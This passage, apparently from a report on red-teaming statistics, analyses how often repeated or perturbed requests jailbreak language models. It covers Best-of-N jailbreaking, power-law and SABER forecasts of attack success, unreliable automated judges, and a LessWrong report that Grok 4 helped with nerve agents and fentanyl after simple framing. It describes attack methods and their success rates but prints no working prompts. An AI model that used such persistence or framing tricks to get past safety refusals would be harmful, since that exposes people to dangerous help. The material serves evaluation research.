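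Two later studies counted preparation time and still found a large advantage for exploratory testing. Itkonen and Mäntylä reanalyzed the 2007 data with the time spent writing test cases included, and Afzal and colleagues made that work part of their sessions. Itkonen and Mäntylä also report that the students in both years had the same training, including a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing, which weakens the complaint about training. That training still falls far short of the skilled practice Bolton has in mind.

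There is less evidence on whether experienced testers find more defects. The practitioners in Afzal and colleagues' experiments had about four years of testing experience on average. Those who did exploratory testing found an average of ten defects each, compared with 7.5 for students, but there were only 12 of them and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the two groups did similarly because everyone knows how a text editor should behave. They had also excluded the weakest third of the students, which would narrow the gap.

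Bolton's criticism matters a lot to a company deciding how to organize its testers, but less for informal probing, because the people who do it are usually novices too. If anything, they are at a disadvantage compared with the students, who knew the program contained defects and, in the first two experiments, were graded partly on how many they found.

### Recognizing a failure when it appears

To find a defect, a tester has to make the program fail and then notice the failure. In software engineering, an oracle is any means of telling right output from wrong. A test case includes an oracle because it states the expected result, but an exploratory tester has to rely on memory and judgment.

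To see how testers do this, Itkonen and colleagues recorded eight professionals in 12 sessions of their ordinary work and asked them to think aloud. The testers recognized failures using three kinds of knowledge:

- Domain knowledge covers the subject the software deals with and what its users are trying to do.
- System knowledge covers how the particular product works, how its features affect one another and where it has failed before.
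- Generic knowledge covers what anyone used to software would notice, such as a crash, an error message or a garbled screen.

The kind of knowledge a tester needed depended on the failure. Generic knowledge was usually enough to recognize error messages and faulty layouts, but recognizing a wrong answer displayed with no sign of a problem depended strongly on domain knowledge. Testers found about a fifth of the failures by accident while checking something else, and they had to know enough to notice them.

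A refusal is about as easy to recognize as an error message. The answer that follows a successful jailbreak is more like an incorrect result, because its importance depends on whether the content is right. Someone who doesn't know chemistry can see that a chatbot has listed reagents and temperatures, but not that the third step would never work, or that a seemingly harmless paragraph of background contains the one detail an expert would worry about. Laypeople may therefore report confidently worded nonsense as a dangerous breach, or mistake a cautiously worded partial answer for a refusal.

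Even trained people miss observable failures. Itkonen cites an experiment in which testers recognized only 70% of them. He also cites studies in which people who write their own spreadsheets and similar programs misjudged between 6% and more than 20% of results. In another experiment, accounting expertise and spreadsheet expertise each helped people find errors in spreadsheets, but people with both did far better than the rest. Judging a jailbreak may likewise require one person who understands how models avoid questions and another who knows the subject.

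Missed failures reduce detection power directly. Let e be the probability that a session produces prohibited output and r the probability that the user recognizes it. Detection power is then

d = e × r.

If a session has a 50% chance of eliciting a failure from a breakable model, and the user has a 70% chance of recognizing that failure, the session has a 35% chance of detecting it. A user who began with a 50% belief that the model was breakable should lower it to 39% after a session in which they noticed no failure. If they were certain to recognize any failure, they should lower it to 33%.

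### What more testers add

One person's low score matters less if a few more people can find the defects that person missed. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) tested this by comparing the students in the two jEdit experiments. Five students working separately with a two-hour limit, for ten hours in total, found 71% more defects than one student who took 9.9 hours.

They offer some explanations from psychology. People tend to test in ways that confirm their first idea of how something works, and five people may start from up to five different ideas. Attention is also narrow, so each additional tester is another chance to notice what the others missed. In a well-known experiment, more than half of the people counting passes in a video of a ball game failed to see someone in a gorilla suit.

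Adding a second tester seems to help find defects more than adding a second technique. In an experiment on small programs that Mäntylä and Itkonen describe, one tester found 56.5% of the defects on average. Two testers using the same technique found 72.1%, and two using different techniques found 74.8%. But larger groups also produce more duplicate and invalid reports that somebody has to sort through.

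Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed a formula in 1993 for how findings grow with the number of people. They were studying usability problems, the things that make software hard to use. Suppose each person has the same probability L of finding any given problem, independently of everyone else. All k people miss it with probability (1 − L)ᵏ, so the share of problems that at least one of them finds is

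1 − (1 − L)ᵏ.

This is the formula for detection power over repeated attempts, with people in place of prompts. Nielsen has given 31% as a typical value of L, the share of problems one person finds. At that rate, two people find 52% of the problems, three find 67% and five find 84%. Designers often cite this calculation as a reason to test a product with only five users.

The curve usually overestimates what groups find. Mäntylä and Itkonen collect results from usability inspections and software testing in which researchers measured both individuals and groups, so the groups' results can be compared with the formula's predictions. The last row below makes the same comparison for jEdit, using the 16% of defects that one student found in the second feature set in 2007 and the roughly 20 of 48 that five students found.

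| People and task | One person found | Size of group | Formula predicts | Group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, small programs | 56.5% | 2 | 81% | 73% |
| Usability experts | 40% | 5 | 92% | 68% |
| Experts in the users' line of work | 25% | 5 | 76% | 55% |
| Students, jEdit | 16% | 5 | 58% | 41% |

The shortfall arises mainly because problems aren't equally easy to find. Suppose half have an L of 60% and the other half an L of 2%. The average is still 31%, but five people find 99% of the easy half and only 10% of the hard half, or 54% overall instead of 84%. Another five people raise the total to just 59%, because almost everything left is hard to find. A group can therefore stop finding many new problems long before it has found them all. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite data on software reviews in which reviewers after the twentieth still found new defects.

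The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Researchers calculate L from only the problems that at least one person found, so any problem that everyone missed makes each person look more effective than they were.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the defects that different testers find to estimate how many remain. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish from a lake, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and check what share is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

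With software, the first tester's finds are the marked fish. Suppose the first tester finds a defects, the second finds b, and m of these are the same. If the testers work independently and all N defects are equally easy to find, the second tester should find the same share of the first tester's defects as of all defects:

m/a = b/N, so N = ab/m.

If one tester finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. The two have found 16 different defects, so about four remain. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 60. The testers have then found 20 different defects and missed about 40. A small overlap therefore suggests that many defects remain.

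Unequal difficulty makes this method unreliable too. Suppose two testers search a program with 100 defects, and each tester has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 easy defects and a 2% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each tester finds 31 on average, and both find about 18 of the same defects, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 31 × 31/18, or about 53 defects in total. The testers have found 44 different defects, so they would conclude that about nine remain, when 56 do. Mäntylä and Itkonen conclude from research in this field that defects differ in how likely people are to detect them, and that reliable estimates need many people.

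When two testers get only refusals, capture-recapture can't estimate the number of weaknesses, because the counts a, b and m are all zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A common correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. This avoids dividing by zero but gives an estimate of zero weaknesses, and it would give the same estimate if each tester had asked only one question.

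### From text editors to refusals

The share of defects one tester finds is also the average probability that a tester finds a particular defect, so it is a rough measure of detection power. If a model had a single weakness, as easy to find as the average defect in jEdit's second feature set, one tester would have about a 16% chance of finding it in a 90-minute session. Finding nothing would lower a 50% belief that the model is breakable to 46%. Five people working separately would have about a 41% chance of finding the weakness, and if none of them did, the belief would fall from 50% to 37%. These numbers are only illustrative, and trials with people attacking language models known to be breakable give more direct estimates.

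The chance of finding a weakness depends heavily on how many there are. The program had 48 defects, so a student who found only a sixth of them still found about eight, and hardly any of these sessions could have ended with none. Itkonen and Mäntylä warn that their findings don't extend to software with very few defects. Similarly, it would be easier to find a weakness in a model that has many separate ones than in a model with a single obscure one, and a user who sees only refusals doesn't know which kind of model they are testing.

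The jEdit researchers also had a list of defects to score people against. Nobody has a complete list of the inputs that would get prohibited help from a commercial chatbot, and it's unclear how to count them, since one technique can have thousands of wordings. So a tester who finds three jailbreaks can't tell whether that is most of them or a tiny fraction.

jEdit stayed the same throughout, and the researchers could repeat a tester's steps to check a report. Afzal and colleagues counted a defect only if they could reproduce it. By that standard, some real jailbreaks would look like false reports, because a chatbot may give prohibited help once and refuse the same prompt the next time. The developer may also have changed a filter in the meantime.

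Nobody was trying to exploit jEdit's defects. When testers find the easy ones and developers fix them, the program gets better for ordinary users. Exploratory testing can therefore help support the claim that a chatbot refuses reliably in ordinary use, but it does much less to support the claim that it withstands attackers.

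## What happens when the same forbidden question is asked a hundred times

The user in the example saw one answer to each wording, drawn at random from the many the model could have given. To see what the other answers might contain, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 prohibited requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, and collected 100 answers to each without changing the wording. The requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

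With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. With 100 answers per request, the keyword rule found at least one success on every request, the classifier on 80% of them and the language model on 50%. An informal manual review found at least one success on about 42%.

The 0% and the 42% are consistent. If every request had the same 0.54% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, 100 attempts per request would produce at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. At that rate, a tester who asked each of 50 questions once would have a 76% chance of seeing only refusals.

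Repetition makes a judge more likely to report a false success, because a judge that reads 100 answers to a request has 100 chances to mistake a useless answer for a helpful one. If it makes this mistake on 1% of useless answers, independently each time, it will report a success on about 63% of requests even if the model never helped. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent answers that contained words from the request and no refusal phrase, which is enough for the keyword rule to count them as successes. The rule's 100% figure is therefore a poor measure of danger. The language model's 50% is more believable, because the manual review largely agreed with it about which requests had succeeded.

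The experiment covers only one small, old model with no classifiers around it. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole procedure, so nobody knows how much the percentages would vary between runs. The manual reviewer also used a subjective standard. The researchers leave open whether training made harmful answers rare without eliminating them, or whether random sampling sometimes produces odd text that happens to satisfy a judge.

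### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues ran a much larger version of the experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They sent 313 unchanged requests to five open models and collected 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0 for comparison.

| Model | Requests that broke with one answer at temperature zero | Requests that broke within 10,000 sampled answers |
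|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look the same in the first column but end up ten points apart. Llama did better than Qwen at first, but worse after about 1,000 answers per request. Phi-4 did only slightly better than either with one answer, but it eventually complied with far fewer requests.

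With 10,000 answers per request, even rare judge errors can make many requests look broken. A judge that mistook one refusal in 10,000 for compliance would mark about 63% of requests as broken for every model. The judge marked only 17.9% for Olmo 3, so if its errors were spread evenly across requests, it mistook at most about one in 50,000 of that model's refusals. Errors at that rate can't account for Llama's 74%, although Llama's answers may have been harder to judge.

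Hardly anyone would ask the same question 10,000 times, and a commercial service might well restrict an account that did. The figures matter more for the claim about ordinary use, because thousands of people may each ask a similar question once.

Angell and colleagues also measured how much wording matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target. The paraphrases often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer was roughly one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Someone who repeats one wording 100 times may therefore miss a failure that another wording would expose within a few attempts.

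Measuring a one-in-eight-million chance by counting failures would take an impractical number of answers, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more likely to comply, collected answers from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer was 100 times as likely in the altered model as in the original, it counted as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 answers, they could estimate chances of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can only use a chat window can't apply it.

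A model's answers to a repeated request vary much more on some subjects than on others. Larsen sent 876 requests to four open models 20 times each, at four temperatures, and sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, didn't get the same kind of answer all 20 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text got fewer than 16 matching answers out of 20, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much.

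### Why the single-attempt rate does not fix the curve

These differences between requests explain why two models with the same ASR@1 can have very different ASR@100. Suppose a model fails on 2% of single attempts. If it fails on every request 2% of the time, the share of requests that break within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest, that share is still 2%.

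Those are the two extremes. With any other arrangement that averages 2%, 100 attempts break between 2% and 87% of the requests. Real models fall in between, as in the middle rows of this table, where the rates follow Beta distributions with an average of 2%.

| How failure rates differ between requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
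| Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 2% | 13% | 39% | 61% |
| 2% of requests always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Under Beta(0.2, 9.8), most requests have a failure rate far below 2% and a few have one far above it. Those few tend to fail early, which leaves later attempts mostly on requests that hardly ever fail. The curve therefore starts at the same point as the others but rises much more slowly.

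### Best-of-N jailbreaking and its power law

Researchers began to study these curves closely after *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) described a simple attack. Software makes small random changes to the appearance of a request, sends it, and repeats this until the model helps or the attempts run out. The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and checked every apparent success by hand.

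Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. With the random changes, it did so on 41% of them after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%. Resending a prompt that had worked produced harmful help only about 20% of the time, so these prompts were not reliable jailbreaks.

Hughes and colleagues also repeated the unchanged requests 500 times at temperature 1. Their results imply that repetition alone succeeded on about 19% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5% with GPT-4o. With random changes to the requests, 500 attempts succeeded on 68%, 24% and 56%, respectively. Repetition alone achieved very little at temperature zero. It was thus a real but limited threat to the leading models of 2024, and much less effective against them than against Llama 2.

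When they plotted the results on logarithmic scales, they got nearly straight lines, which fit the formula

−log(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. A relationship of this form is a power law. By fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests, they could forecast the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that broke most often.

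A power law is surprising here because the chance that a model refuses the same request N times should shrink exponentially, much faster than any power law. If each attempt has probability p of getting past the refusal, that chance is (1 − p)^N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from Best-of-N jailbreaking and found exponential curves for individual requests, as the formula predicts, with the power law appearing only in the average across requests.

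The power law comes from the requests that are hardest to break. After N attempts, most requests with a failure rate well above 1/N have broken, and most with a rate well below 1/N have not, so the share still unbroken is roughly the share with rates below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/N, the average across requests follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, and also proved that under mild conditions a power law appears only if enough requests have rates close to zero. This also explains why Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the original experiments, broke faster than the power law predicted. All of its requests broke within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard ones to slow the average down.

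### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method called SABER, which assumes that failure rates across requests follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. In this model α and β describe how real requests differ, rather than what a tester believes about a single rate. Averaging the survival chance (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)],

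where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N this is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The method has three steps:

1. Send each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable.
3. Take the share of requests that survived n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^α to get the share that should survive N.

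The third step avoids C, which makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in β.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with two judges and 159 requests. They collected 10,000 attempts per request, then used only 100 of them to predict ASR@1000. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points. A naive method, which assumed that each request's true failure rate equaled the rate in its 100 attempts, had an average error of 12.04 points.

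For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the naive method forecast an ASR@1000 of 63.4%, but the true figure was 75.2%. That forecast is essentially the share of requests that had already broken within 100 attempts, because the method gives any request with no success so far a zero chance of succeeding later. SABER estimates how many of the unbroken requests will break later. The fitted α was 0.16, so ten times as many attempts should multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−0.16), or 0.69. That reduces the unbroken share from 37% to about 25%, which gives a forecast of roughly 75%.

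Ten attempts per request were sometimes enough for an accurate forecast. For another attack on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues used ten attempts per request to predict an ASR@50 of 93.05%, close to the true value of 93.3%. The naive forecast was 70.57%.

The value of α can matter more than the success rate on the first attempt, because a larger α means that success grows faster with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a trained model to write additions to the request had a single-attempt success rate of about 27%, according to the fitted distributions, compared with about 15% for Best-of-N jailbreaking, which changes the request at random. Best-of-N had overtaken the trained model by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. Its α was 0.37, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduced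 the share of unbroken requests to 43% of its previous value, compared with 69% for the trained model. Feng and colleagues remark that risk rises rapidly when α is small, but their own formula shows the opposite.

### Where the forecasts become doubtful

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that doesn't always hold. It fit the data in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge that Feng and colleagues checked. Poor fits tended to occur when unusually many requests almost never or almost always failed. The forecasts were more often too low than too high, and the largest average error for any one combination was six points.

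The assumption also implies that every request eventually breaks. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues propose a variant in which a share π of requests never breaks, so ASR@N approaches 1 − π as N grows. No finite test can distinguish such a request from one that breaks once in a billion attempts, so an estimate of π depends heavily on the distribution of success rates assumed for the other requests.

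Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the fixed power law. In his model, the logarithms of the failure rates follow roughly a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent then rises slowly with the number of attempts instead of staying at α. Biroli tested both versions on two small Qwen models. He fitted each version to 300 answers to each of 100 random variations of every request, then compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 variations with one answer each. His forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while those from the Beta distribution were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

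The two results conflict less than Biroli's criticism suggests. Feng and colleagues mostly forecast results for ten times as many attempts as they had observed, while Biroli extended the number of variations a hundredfold. On the smaller Qwen model, the two versions were equally accurate up to about 300 variations. SABER seems reasonable for modest extrapolations, but much larger ones need more caution.

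Both depend on the judge, however. In a blind human review of 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model, only 14% of those that Biroli's main automatic judge had marked as harmful were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's model still extrapolated well with the stricter judge, but the success rates were much lower, and up to 43 of the 400 requests never got an answer that this judge marked as harmful. The model can therefore predict a judge's verdicts accurately without necessarily predicting harm accurately.

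Little evidence of this kind exists for the strongest current models. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive ones because of cost, and Biroli cites computing limits and the providers' terms of service. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from Claude Fable 5 under automated attacks, each confirmed by at least four of five judges. These failures show that persistence can still work, but the attacks did much more than repeat a question. The study also gives rates per attempt rather than per request, so its results can't be converted to an ASR@N. A later section covers a smaller test that repeats requests ten times on frontier models.

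### What a user would need to record

Someone who wanted to estimate such a curve from a chat window would need a different kind of session from the one in the example. For each request, they would have to write down:

- the exact wording, and how they chose the request
- how many times they sent it, in a new conversation each time
- how many answers counted as successes, and by what rule
- the model version and settings, and any notice that a filter or another model had stepped in.

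Each attempt needs a new conversation because the method assumes independent attempts, and a model that can see its earlier refusal may repeat it. The answers also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct answers to a request by the number of attempts. A result near 1 indicates that the attempts varied. If the same refusal comes back word for word 100 times, the user has probably made closer to one attempt than 100.

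The example session fails at the second item. Trying each of twenty requests once gives information only about the average failure rate. The distributions Beta(1, 49) and Beta(0.2, 9.8) both have an average of 2%, so they fit any set of single attempts equally well, but they predict an ASR@100 of 67% and 39% respectively. Even single attempts on 10,000 requests wouldn't show which is right.

A second attempt at each request would start to separate them by showing how often harmful answers repeat. Suppose a request has just produced a harmful answer and the user sends it again. If every request produces one 2% of the time, the chance of another is 2%. That chance is 3.9% under Beta(1, 49), 10.9% under Beta(0.2, 9.8), and 100% if certain requests always produce one. The more often harmful answers repeat on the same requests, the more slowly the curve rises.

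The number of repetitions needed depends on the purpose. Larsen wanted to know how a model usually responds to a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer at temperature zero matched the usual verdict more than 97% of the time, while matching it that often when the temperature varied took ten answers. Ten answers are far too few to find rare failures. After a model refuses the same request ten times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that request is still 26%, and after 100 refusals in a row it is 3%.

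The number of requests also affects how well the curve can be estimated. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Their average error in predicting ASR@1000 rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.9 with 40. A forecast from twenty requests would be even rougher.

The user also needs some attempts to get past the model's refusals. If the model refuses each of twenty requests all ten times, the best-fitting distribution puts every failure rate at zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. The 200 refusals still support an upper bound, but they don't show how fast the risk would grow with more attempts.

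A user who only wants to find a failure has a better chance with many different requests than with a few repeated ones. Suppose the user picks requests at random from a large pool whose failure rates follow Beta(0.2, 9.8). Asking twenty of them once each gives a 33% chance of at least one failure. Asking the same twenty ten times each raises the chance to 94%, while asking 200 different requests once each raises it to 98%.

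## What one reported jailbreak shows

On July 9, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4. Over the next two days, an anonymous user asked it about seven prohibited subjects: two nerve agents, fentanyl, extremist propaganda, nuclear weapons, plague bacteria and suicide. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, the user reported that Grok 4 had helped with all seven.

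The user's most complicated additions were a claim of educational purpose and an instruction to ignore irrelevant instructions, though the user also worded some requests indirectly. They did not use role-play, gradual escalation or other elaborate techniques. The prompts were not quite plain requests, but they took no skill to write.

The post leaves out how many times the user tried each request and whether any other requests failed. The user judged the answers by reading them and didn't check whether the instructions would work, though they conceded that the nuclear answer was not very actionable. They didn't test requests involving malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons.

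### How xAI responded

On July 15, the user updated the post to say that xAI had introduced crude keyword filters, which didn't stop any of the methods it described. A day later, the user reported a short conversation with a member of xAI's safety staff, who received further details privately. The user had seen no other changes at that point.

Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out the missing documentation. Futurism quoted Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, as saying it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests measure what a model can do, so xAI could have run them without checking the model's refusals.

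xAI published its own results on August 20, six weeks after the release. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company had put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. It also used filters for subjects including biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-harm. It then tested thousands of harmful queries in six languages, with another model as the judge. The share that Grok 4 answered was 0.00 for queries without a jailbreak and at most 0.01 with one. Because xAI rounded to two decimals, 0.00 could mean anything up to half a percent, or 15 answers in 3,000 queries.

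The forum post and the model card could both be accurate. xAI changed the system between the two, and its test queries showed clear criminal intent, while some of the forum user's requests came with an innocent excuse. The card doesn't mention the post or retest its requests, so it's unclear whether the post led to any of the changes. Microsoft's catalog page for the model, *Grok 4*, provides some independent support for the user's general impression. Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered through the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

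### One success outweighs many refusals, for one kind of claim

A single genuine answer about nerve agents refutes the claim that Grok 4 never gives such answers, a claim that even a thousand refusals wouldn't prove. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people often use red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as this kind of "existence proof", without trying to measure how often attacks succeed.

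Under Bayes' rule, one genuine jailbreak reduces the odds that the model never helps to zero, however confident the tester was beforehand, because a jailbreak would be impossible if that claim were true. A session that finds no jailbreak leaves some doubt about the claim unless the session was certain to find any weakness.

Few people doubt that a chatbot will sometimes fail. The more useful claim is usually that it rarely fails, and one successful jailbreak is much weaker evidence against that. If one of twenty independent attempts succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

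The Grok 4 post omits the number of attempts, which greatly affects what readers can conclude from it. If the user made exactly seven independent attempts and all succeeded, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/7), or 65%. A model that helped only 10% of the time would produce seven successes in seven attempts about once in ten million sessions. But if the user allowed up to twenty attempts per subject and reported only the ones that worked, the same model would have a 40% chance of helping at least once on all seven subjects. The post reads as though the requests worked easily, which makes the second possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

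### When a success isn't one

The asymmetry holds only if the jailbreak really succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues, whose repetition experiment showed how much judges can disagree, also compared eight jailbreaks using 50 requests on three small open models. The table gives the average success rates for three of the jailbreaks.

| Judge | Translation into less common languages | Fictional scenario | Persuasion |
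|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 96.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Language model grading substance | 2.7% | 37.3% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the keyword rule and the worst according to the language model. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted these answers as successes, although they gave no help with the request.

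The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier gave translation a much higher score than the language model did, and the fictional scenario a much lower one. They may be measuring different things, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which judge was right about each answer.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared automatic judges with people in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack, including simply asking. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges did only slightly better than chance. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

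These were difficult cases. Another automatic judge had already marked every answer as harmful, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But this is also the situation of someone who has just found an apparent jailbreak. Schwinn and colleagues found that on one small model, Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest success rate of the attacks they compared before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. (Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their original experiments by checking every apparent success by hand.)

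False successes matter most when real ones are rare. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

ta + f(1 − a).

If a model actually helps in 1% of attempts, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of those successes but also marks 5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 5.85%. Only about 15% of the reported successes are then real.

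A person reading the answers can judge compliance better than a keyword rule, because a person would soon recognize a retranslated question. The Grok 4 user was probably right that the model had complied, but it is harder to tell whether it had complied correctly. The people labeling answers for Schwinn and colleagues didn't have to decide that, since they counted code that wouldn't run as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

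### Judges that change their minds

An automatic judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measures how much this affects success rates. It tests four attacks on five open models, using two versions of the judge Llama Guard. It first counts a jailbreak as successful after one harmful verdict, then requires ten in a row.

The stricter rule lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack that used another model to refine its prompts, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts made no difference. They concluded that the drop came entirely from randomness in the judge, so it doesn't mean the attacks had become less effective.

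If the judge marks a borderline answer as harmful 90% of the time, the answer has only a 35% chance of being marked harmful ten times in a row. If the judge is evenly split, that chance is 0.1%. More randomness in the judge therefore makes it harder for an attack to count as successful under a rule that requires ten harmful verdicts. Under that rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the measured success of one attack from 86% to 32%.

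A judge model at temperature zero will usually repeat a mistaken verdict as reliably as a correct one, so Monteuuis and colleagues go too far in treating a consistent verdict as a sign of genuine harm. Their exact percentages are also uncertain, since they attribute some of the variation between runs to an evaluation set of only ten prompts. A user with one surprising answer would do better to reread it later or have someone else read it without knowing the first verdict.

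### Does it work again, and on anything else?

A genuine success may still be a response the model rarely gives to that prompt, as many successes in Best-of-N jailbreaking are. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same response again either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting, and the answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

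Attackers can select for reliability. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had passed ten checks in a row during the search, success under the strict evaluation rose by 12 to 30 points. An unreliable jailbreak can still be good enough for someone who needs only one answer and can keep trying. But a user who reports such a jailbreak should say that it doesn't always work.

A jailbreak's reliability doesn't show its breadth, because a prompt that works every time on one ambiguous question may not work on any other. Anthropic would class such a prompt as a minor jailbreak. The Grok 4 post is stronger evidence than a single success because similar wording apparently worked on subjects as different as drugs and propaganda. The user added in the comments that other wordings produced similar answers, especially late in a conversation. This suggests a general weakness in the model's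 refusals at the time, although seven subjects chosen by one person can't show how far the weakness extended.

The weakness may then disappear, or it may only seem to. A filter that looks for particular words can stop the reported prompt while a reworded version still gets through, which is how the user described xAI's first filters. Later tests by xAI give broader evidence. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that this later model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. xAI tested the underlying model's robustness with its own set of single-message jailbreak templates. The results are good evidence about those templates, but not about an attacker who spreads the request over several messages or writes a new prompt after each refusal.

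### The jailbreak tax

Even a jailbreak that reliably gets past a model's refusals may produce poor answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse a model's answers become when it is jailbroken. This is hard to measure with bomb instructions, because grading them takes an expert and there is usually no version of the model without refusals to compare against. The researchers instead made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers.

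They used multiple-choice biology questions and mathematics problems. For the Llama 3.1 models, they produced refusals through system prompts or additional training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drugs, which triggered the refusals it already had. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and counted correct answers among the responses that weren't refusals. If B is the model's accuracy without the imposed refusals and J is its accuracy when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

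(B − J)/B.

The tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, was as high as 92% for mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the grade-school problems, but only about 8% under an attack in which another model rewrote the prompt, a tax of 91%. In one example, the correct answer was 20 kilograms, but the jailbroken model split up the shipments wrongly and answered 7. Its explanation was detailed enough that a reader who didn't check the arithmetic might have believed it.

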